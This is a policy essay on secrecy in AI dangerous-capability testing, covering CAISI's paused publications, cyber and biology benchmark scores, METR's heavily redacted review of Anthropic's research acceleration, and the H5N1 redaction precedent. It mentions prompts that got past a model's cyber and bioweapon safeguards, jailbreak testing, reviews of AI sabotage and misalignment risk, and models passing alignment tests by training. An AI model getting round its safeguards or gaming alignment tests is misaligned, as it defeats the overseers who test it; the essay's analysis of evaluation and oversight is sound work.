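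The instruction was broader than the order. It applied to CAISI's reviews of models in general, and the officials' reported concerns included biological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Section 3 does not require CAISI to stop publishing, even on cyber capability. The pause seems to have been a separate management decision, and the government has not published the instruction or the reasons for it. People familiar with the matter also told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group, so part of the dispute may have been about which group should do that work.

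The government then treated its new framework for testing AI models in much the same way. Officials finished it on schedule, but on 4 August they would not say whether they would release it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They planned to brief selected companies that day. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

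### The arguments over secrecy

Governments have serious national-security reasons to classify cyber evaluations. A realistic test may use an unfixed flaw in real software, possibly one that only the NSA knows about. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from detailed results which attacks American testers can recognise. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

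An episode later in June shows why officials worry about a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. The administration directed Anthropic to cut off access to its model Fable 5, and the company disabled it. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, the *Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar said officials feared that certain prompts could get around the model's protections against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Publishing those prompts while the model was online would have been reckless. But few specifics became public, so outsiders could not judge whether the weakness was serious enough to justify taking a commercial product off the market.

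Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, argued for publication in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) said that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), is blunter than the letter, in which he accepts that some results should stay secret.

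Budd's argument is strongest for results that people can act on. A hospital choosing a model needs to know whether an attacker can hijack it through a malicious email, and a classified report doesn't help the hospital. The argument is weaker for measurements of how well a model writes exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), since few customers would change their plans because of the exact figure.

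Other critics worry more about power than research. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the framework, told Marcus that secret terms and criteria invite corruption, as well as mistakes that more openness could prevent. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small company can't easily decide whether to join a voluntary scheme when only its larger competitors have read the rules. This objection applies to the framework, not the benchmarks. The national-security case for keeping the framework secret is weaker, because a rule about who gets early access to a model would not help anyone break into a network.

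The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts classified testing but objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside can catch an error. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers. But several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less able to resist pressure from the NSA than from a developer such as OpenAI.

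Secrecy also carries a security risk. Classification is less reliable at stopping spies than at keeping out the public, and the Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could themselves become targets.

### What CAISI has published since

CAISI was soon publishing again, at least about Chinese models. On 17 July, less than six weeks after the *Journal*'s report, NIST released a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own machines) from the Chinese company Z.ai. A joint test with the UK of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed six days later. The framework was not due until 1 August, so either the pause ended early or it never applied to Chinese models. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August.

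CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is fairly open. Although its subject is a Chinese model, it also names three American models and gives their scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of exploit-building milestones reached | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: share of hacking challenges solved | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

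Results on American models have appeared since the pause. These results matter most for measuring danger because CAISI tested the models' capabilities with the developers' system-level safeguards switched off. The public could not use the models in that state, and Anthropic had at first offered Mythos Preview only to a limited group of organisations.

The report gives each model's computing limit on the main tests and the software CAISI used to run them. ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives the vulnerable code and the fix for each flaw. Publishing a total score on such a test reveals little, since the flaws and fixes are already known.

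CAISI was more guarded about its private tests. It said its cyber safeguards test consisted of 30 openly malicious requests, on subjects such as sabotage and evading defences, but did not publish them. It tried 30 publicly known ways of getting past each model's refusals. It described the biology test only as "select sensitive biological queries", without giving their number or topics. That test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these queries than the American models did, but this doesn't show whether it would help anyone make a weapon.

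The Kimi K3 report is shorter and less specific about American models. The two governments tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. CAISI (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which CAISI does not name in its written findings. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. CAISI acknowledges that the network test was limited, since the network had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way through it.

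Shorter reports can leave out information that readers need to reconcile results. The Kimi K3 page gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but the assessment from the week before gives 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. CAISI may have changed the settings or run the test again, but the page does not explain the difference, so an outsider can't tell which figure to use.

CAISI, now CAISSI, has also continued to produce tools and guidance. In October the company Scale published a benchmark called DualChem, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes as a way to help agencies determine the risk of AI models in chemistry. In November the centre released its NIST draft on uplift studies for comment. The government evidently doesn't regard everything about dangerous-capability testing as secret. But NIST's list for early December has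 no standalone assessment of an American model from after the pause.

### Hazard, trade secrecy or policy

If danger were the main reason for this pattern, CAISI would be most careful with open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and its users can strip out its safeguards. Yet CAISI publicly reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, and that it never refused to help in ten exploit-building tasks. An attacker could use these findings to choose a free model. Defenders need the warning too, which is a good reason to publish the findings, but the same reason applies to American models.

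Officials could plausibly argue that transcripts and step-by-step results should stay secret because American models are more capable, which makes details about them more useful to an attacker. That argument does not explain withholding totals, which others publish. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the private testing company Irregular, reports that the OpenAI model solved 39% of Irregular's hard cyber challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A similar government figure would have added little danger, and it would have come from a tester that OpenAI doesn't pay.

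Confidentiality fits the facts better. CAISI can download a Chinese model and test it on its own servers without asking anyone, as it did with GLM-5.2. It needs a company's cooperation to test an American model before release or with the safeguards off, and the company may set conditions. This would explain why the difference in how CAISI reports on Chinese and American models goes back to 2025, well before the pause. Confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI published scores for Mythos Preview, presumably with Anthropic's consent, and developers publish many similar figures themselves.

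The remaining explanation is policy. A report that a Chinese model lags behind American ones suits an administration that wants American companies to win, while a report that an American model is dangerous may not. Budd praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, so this purpose is not hidden. Most likely, confidentiality agreements meant that CAISI normally said nothing about American models, and policy determined the exceptions. Hazard probably explains what CAISI left out of its reports better than it explains which models it reported on. The texts of the June instruction and the testing agreements would settle much of this, but neither is public.

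### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers for early access, but it publishes detailed findings about named American models. On 1 December 2026 it released *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models broke into this one without help in every run they completed, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed to do so in any run.

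The Institute disclosed that the network was hardened, that nobody had planted a way in, and that both models had done original security research to succeed. It reported a median cost of $168 per attack by GPT-6.2 Astra. It also stated that OpenAI's safeguards were off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. Disclosing the error was embarrassing but would help no attacker, and readers need to know about it because it made the task easier. The Institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber capability.

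These findings are more alarming than anything in CAISI's summer reports, but an attacker would gain little from them without the exploits or the route through the network. The figures belong to the outer layers of an evaluation record (the conclusion, the scores and the general method), and they show how capable the models were and how artificial the conditions were.

AISI withholds some test details and results. The Kimi K3 page, which it wrote with CAISI, describes a simulated network of about 20 machines, representing roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert, but does not list the 32 steps. AISI's July comparison of open-weight models drew partly on internal tests from 2025, so it evidently runs more tests than it reports at the time. Its public reports do not show how it chooses what to publish, or whether a developer has ever persuaded it to withhold a bad result.

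The British results weaken two of the explanations for CAISI's silence. A government institute can publish serious cyber findings about an American model without explaining how to carry out an attack, and a testing relationship with OpenAI does not have to prevent publication. The White House also protects very little by classifying an American score if the British government tests the same model and publishes its results.

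### Nuclear information

An official has to decide to classify a cyber result, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. The Act calls this information Restricted Data, and lawyers often describe it as "born secret". It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of that material to produce energy.

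The government has argued that this applies even to people who never had access to official secrets. In 1979 it sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the journalist Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, and no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows Congress to make a private person's deductions secret.

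An AI model that combines scattered public facts is doing something quite like what Morland did. If Heron worked out a correct detail of a bomb design, its answer might be Restricted Data, even though nobody at Aldermoor had a clearance or knew that the answer was right. No court appears to have considered this question.

Marking the answers is also risky. If an expert with a clearance marks one of Heron's answers correct, the mark confirms a secret to anyone who has read the answer. Scores from a biology test are usually much safer to release than the transcripts, but in a nuclear test, the marks beside the model's answers could be the most sensitive part of the file. A single total for 100 questions would reveal far less.

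Companies therefore publish little about nuclear capability. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic said that it did not run its own nuclear tests and relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The agency gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results. OpenAI instead wrote test questions from unclassified material and reported the scores in its system card for o1 (2024), but acknowledged that without classified information it could not accurately assess some steps in developing a weapon.

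Some information about the safeguards is public. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the agency had built a filter that separated worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. That figure measures how well the filter sorts conversations, not what the model could do without it.

This degree of secrecy is easier to defend for nuclear weapons than for computer attacks. A bomb design stays useful for decades, and few people outside government have a legitimate need for it. Private researchers find many software flaws, a fix can make a flaw useless to attackers within weeks, and the people who must install the fix mostly work outside government. The order's separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities depends on telling those people about the flaws. Biology is in between, because dangerous methods can remain useful for a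 long time but much of the expertise is in universities and companies.

Under the nuclear arrangement, the government keeps the details and gives Anthropic only high-level metrics. Anthropic can tighten its safeguards when the agency reports a problem, but it would struggle to notice if the testers had used the wrong version of Claude or marked an answer incorrectly.

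## How developers redact their reports and who checks

When a developer tests its own model for biological or cyber risk, it publishes a summary and withholds the details. Companies mostly leave sensitive material out instead of blacking it out, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. A reviewer who has seen that evidence can help them decide.

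### Three model reports

Three reports from 2025 show what companies tend to omit. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with Claude scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic kept the plans and the marking scheme private, so readers cannot check how the plans were scored.

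In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in biology as a precaution. It said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm. If that classification was wrong, it erred on the side of caution, so outsiders have more need to check OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 fell short of the same level for cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind's safety framework report on Gemini 3 Pro gave its biological result mainly as a qualitative judgement. It found that the model provided accurate and occasionally usable information, but that its instructions were generally too incomplete to help an attacker much. Nobody outside the company can tell from this how close the model came to the threshold.

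| Report | What the company published | What it kept back | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Conclusions, scores and an outline of the methods | Most test items, marking schemes and transcripts | Results on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges |
| GPT-5 | Conclusions, scores and an outline of the methods | Most test items and transcripts | Little, because OpenAI relied mostly on private tests |
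| Gemini 3 Pro | Conclusions, some cyber scores and a brief outline of the methods | Most test items and transcripts, and much of the detail behind the biology judgement | Little, because Google relied mostly on private tests |

None of the three companies gave a separate reason for each of its omissions. Anthropic later wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could be useful to malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It proposed to show this information to outside evaluators, who would publish their conclusions.

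A company can also disclose more than it has to. In its August 2026 risk report, which covers its models as a group, Anthropic revealed that a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon. The admission was embarrassing, and outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap themselves. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, took the candour as a good sign, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version can't check.

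### A standard for what to include

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets out what a report on a chemical or biological benchmark should cover: the threat the test relates to, how the evaluators built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and a human baseline performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. A three-page template lays out these items as a form, which makes it easier to see when a company has left one out, such as the human baseline.

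For sensitive material, STREAM accepts a substitute, such as a censored sample question or an independent body's assurance. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined included even a sample question.

The standard covers benchmarks, so it would apply to Heron's written questions but not to Aldermoor's laboratory trial. It also can't show whether a company's statements on the form are true.

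### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most revealing recent case of a developer redacting an outside review concerned the pace of AI research rather than weapons. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI helps to build its successors, each new model may arrive sooner and leave less time for testing.

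METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reviewers held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model. But it could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

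METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous about this estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The public evidence is mostly a composite benchmark score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. On this evidence alone, a sceptic could argue that very little had changed.

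METR also relied on evidence that readers can't see. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. Readers therefore don't learn why METR saw no clear bottleneck, perhaps its most important finding for anyone planning ahead.

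Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

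That judgement was also harder than checking a single fact. Two honest reviewers would almost certainly agree on whether Heron answered 52 of 80 questions correctly. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access could have reached a different conclusion.

Many people will see only the headline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks and has a wide range around it.

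### Slightly less than two

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this on the day the report came out.

The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

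The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than any realistic margin of error. Aldermoor's announcement that Heron is "below the threshold" has the same fault, because the company's trial was too small to show whether it is. Both statements give the central estimate accurately but mislead readers about how much the company knows.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic had also worded a sentence more confidently in the public version than in its internal one. A redaction log would not have exposed this difference, which only someone with both versions could notice.

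Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI rather than, say, more computing power. Because an expectation is enough, Anthropic could meet the threshold before it observed a doubling with its current models.

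In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

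METR's report may have prompted the change, but Anthropic had already called the threshold imminent, so the timing is weak evidence that it did. Companies also have a stronger reason to be careful in an S-1 than in a risk report. Investors can sue over materially misleading statements in an S-1, but the people a dangerous model might harm have no similar claim over a misleading sentence in a risk report.

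### How the terms of review changed

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times before, on varying terms.

| Review | What METR saw | What it told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage by AI models | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus further private evidence | It considered the redactions justified |
| March 2026, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | It summarised the redactions |
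| May 2026, on automated research | The report and some non-public material | It had no specific redactions to assess |
| 20 October 2026, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing |
| 5 November 2026, on research acceleration | Extensive internal data and interviews | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

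For the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR and Anthropic each revised their documents several times as METR asked for more evidence. This gave METR better evidence, but readers of the final text can't see what either side first wrote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again covered both Anthropic's argument and the passages Anthropic had removed.

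The May review shows why checking redactions isn't enough. Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence it summarised or left out, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR said in its updated review that it had not considered whether leaving this material out was appropriate. But METR (2026) explained in its summary that it had found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". Knowing about this mistake would not help an attacker or competitor, and a reader of Anthropic's published summary could not have caught it.

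METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. If it had relied on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer's agreement with a conclusion can therefore be very weak evidence that the published case for it is good.

The terms for the review of 20 October were much stricter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether. The company made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions, though it edited some wording and improved part of its method after feedback. If Anthropic had blocked publication, readers might never have known that the review existed.

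By then, Anthropic had announced better terms. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff would get company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. This is an improvement because a developer has less power over a reviewer when it can't block an unfavorable conclusion. But the November assessment shows how much evidence a developer can still remove without a veto.

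### What a redaction statement can convey

METR has also made public statements about redactions in its work with other companies. After its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of these removals had affected the conclusions or tone. For its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

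Such a statement is most useful when it is specific. Suppose Aldermoor publishes its ratio of 1.75 but redacts a second trial, in which a sheet of prompts that defeated Heron's refusals raised the ratio to 2.5. If a reviewer wrote only "Aldermoor made redactions", readers would not know that the redacted result was higher. The reviewer could warn them without revealing the prompts by writing "The redacted evidence suggests greater uplift than the published evidence."

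METR's stated right at Anthropic covers disclosing whether its findings depended on redacted information, but doesn't mention disclosing whether that information suggests more or less risk. Disclosing this too would reveal few of a developer's secrets but could do considerable harm to its reputation, which is a reason to agree on the right in the contract before anyone knows the results.

A statement of this kind cannot cover material the reviewer never saw. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, so a list of the requests it refused would also help readers.

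### Secrecy to avoid helping competitors

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and did not mention weapons. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, gave much the same explanation in public, also without mentioning weapons, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

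This reason could be ordinary commercial secrecy, since details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to a rival. It could also be a concern about safety. Anthropic's chief executive has called on the industry to slow down, and if faster progress is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it would endanger everyone. The details would then count as an information hazard in Bostrom's broad sense. Someone who thinks the pace is harmless would see only the commercial interest. Both motives justify the same redactions, so readers can't tell from the redactions which motive is behind them.

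Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. The company refused on 4 December. In her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and described this as a trade-off the company was still assessing.

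Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted the case against publishing commercially sensitive material but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is stronger. Members of Parliament don't train frontier models, so a confidential copy would help a competitor only if it leaked. A leak is a serious possibility, and the committee may not have the expertise to interpret ambiguous research data. Anthropic could address both problems by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report on its premises. Mowshowitz was willing to accept heavy redaction if the alternative was no assessment at all, but he wants the US Congress to see the full version and supports a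 proposal to subpoena the company.

### Giving a reason for each passage

Courts are stricter about secrecy. The *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a copyright case, requires a party that wants to keep part of a filing secret to list each passage and specify the legitimate interest at stake, the injury disclosure would cause, and why fewer redactions would not be enough. The party must support these claims, and for pleadings and briefs it must file both a redacted and an unredacted copy.

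Aldermoor could keep a log in the same form.

| Passage | Interest | Injury from disclosure | Why not redact less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts in the method section | Public safety | Readers could get past Heron's refusals | A reader could easily guess a few missing words |
| Cost of the testing software | Trade secrecy | A rival could copy Aldermoor's budget | A rounded figure would do, so the redaction is too broad |
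| Share of answers marked wrongly | None | Embarrassment | Aldermoor should publish it |

To write the log, the company has to notice that the second redaction is too wide and the third has no justification. The public version might have to leave out the injury column, since a precise description of the danger can point to the weakness, but a reviewer could still read the complete log. State laws such as California's SB 53 already require a developer to describe and justify its redactions, but not to explain why it couldn't remove less.

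METR's table of redacted evidence partly reproduces the scrutiny that redactions get in court. It covers the important items, but Anthropic gave one general reason for all of its redactions. A judge with the redacted and unredacted copies can also reject a weak claim to secrecy, whereas METR could only tell readers that it had lost the evidence to redaction.

### The auditors due by the end of December

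AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire theirs by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to check against.

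Neither the announced deadline nor Anthropic's account of the pledge specifies what the auditors may publish, so an auditor could meet the commitment by sending a private letter to the board. Anthropic has said that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. How useful the other companies' auditors are to the public will depend largely on their contracts, which should at least guarantee the right to state a conclusion, report refused requests and say whether redactions matter.

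Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. An auditor normally checks a standardised claim against an accepted rule. AI companies don't make such claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. A good score on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass. She argues that if experts still disagree about what the evidence means, they need to see it and debate it in public, and that an auditor's private verdict would cut this debate short.

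Her objection applies strongly to METR's acceleration study, where the evidence was ambiguous and the methods were new. It is weaker for biological test items, because reviewers can check whether evaluators used the right model and marked the answers correctly, and because publishing the answer key would do harm that publishing an estimate of research speed would not. Private review is easiest to defend when the hidden material is dangerous and the question is fairly narrow.

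### Who chooses the reviewer

Critics of outside review can also object that the company under review chooses the reviewer and often pays it. An evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to soften its findings, and a company can favour evaluators with a reputation for leniency. Under Anthropic's own criteria, which address part of this problem, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

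METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free tokens (free use of Anthropic's models), mostly to analyse data. METR acknowledges on its website that the companies it has worked with provide access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. The access probably matters more than the money, because METR could find another donor but only Anthropic can give it access to the company.

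The record so far suggests that METR has kept its independence. It said publicly that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that the August report might have missed a crossed threshold, and it got more access after the first criticism. That is encouraging, but it concerns one reviewer and one unusually willing company. It can't show what happens when a company stops inviting its critics, because there are then no reviews to examine.

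Companies can also refuse government testers. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. White wrote in a December letter that the company still works with the UK's AI Security Institute and values the partnership. But as long as testing is voluntary, a public body faces much the same pressure as METR to stay on good terms with the developer.

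A regulator could remove most of that pressure by assigning reviewers from an approved list and paying them from a levy on all developers. A reviewer who published an unwelcome finding would then not lose the next job. This would require a statute to compel access and a regulator with enough expertise to tell good evaluators from bad ones. Until then, a developer could make its choice of reviewer more credible by committing to a fixed term of several years, so that it couldn't drop the reviewer after the first unfavorable report.

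## Redaction in biology: the H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

AI companies usually decide for themselves what to cut from a report, and outsiders argue about it afterwards. Biologists argued about what to cut from two bird flu papers before they were published. In December 2011 the US government asked two journals to leave out the details and promised to find a way to give them to scientists who needed them. The government had not found a way by the end of March 2012, when its advisers recommended publishing both papers.

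### Two papers and a request

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it kills many of those it does infect. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, nearly all in people who had been close to infected poultry. Scientists didn't know whether the virus could ever spread easily from person to person. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigated this in ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a virus that spread through the air between animals in separate cages. Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka his to the British journal *Nature*.

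In October 2011 the papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside scientists, lawyers and security experts that advises the government. Its members spent more than five weeks on them, including over 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. They unanimously opposed publishing the papers in full. They recommended publishing redacted versions instead, but only by a split vote, as the acting chairman, the microbiologist Paul Keim, testified in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012).

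On 20 December NIH announced that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had passed the recommendation to the authors and journals, asking them to publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The request was not binding. HHS has no authority over journals, and in 2005 it had failed to dissuade one from publishing a paper that raised security concerns (Gottron and Shea, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, Congressional Research Service, 2013).

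Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that the journal's response would depend heavily on a written, transparent plan for giving the omitted information to responsible scientists who asked for it. HHS said only that it was working on such a plan.

Keim told CIDRAP News that the details would eventually get out, but that a delay could give work on vaccines and drugs a head start (*US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, 2011). Delay is a more realistic aim than permanent secrecy, and it means that a later leak would not by itself have proved the redaction a failure.

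### Why the sharing scheme was not ready

In February 2012 the WHO invited 22 people, including the two researchers, to a meeting in Geneva. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and decided that redaction was "not viable" for these papers. The WHO's account of the meeting, reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013), gives two main reasons. Nobody had a practical way to send the details to laboratories around the world and keep them confidential. Knowledgeable scientists could also work out what was missing, because the methods were not new.

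Most of those present were flu researchers, who had professional reasons to favour publication. But they had compared the two versions, so their opinion that experts could fill the gaps deserves some weight. Redaction might still have hindered less expert readers. One board member, Arturo Casadevall, disliked redaction but came to accept it because he thought the experiments were too easy to repeat from detailed instructions.

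A sharing scheme also needed an administrator. Gottron and Shea list the questions HHS would have had to settle: who would store the information, how to vet current and future researchers, what penalty would deter them from passing it on, and how to share it across borders. A scientist who used the restricted details in new work would also have had trouble publishing it.

Export controls made it legally difficult to redact the papers. US rules restrict the transfer of some technical information about dangerous pathogens to foreigners, even inside the United States. Fundamental research is exempt, but only if the researchers share their results freely. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that the two teams lost this exemption when they reluctantly agreed to the government's request to limit distribution. They therefore faced stricter rules than if they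 had planned to publish everything. Before the board met again in March, the organisers needed special licences from the US and Dutch governments so that international experts could read the revised papers. The experts received paper copies and had to return them.

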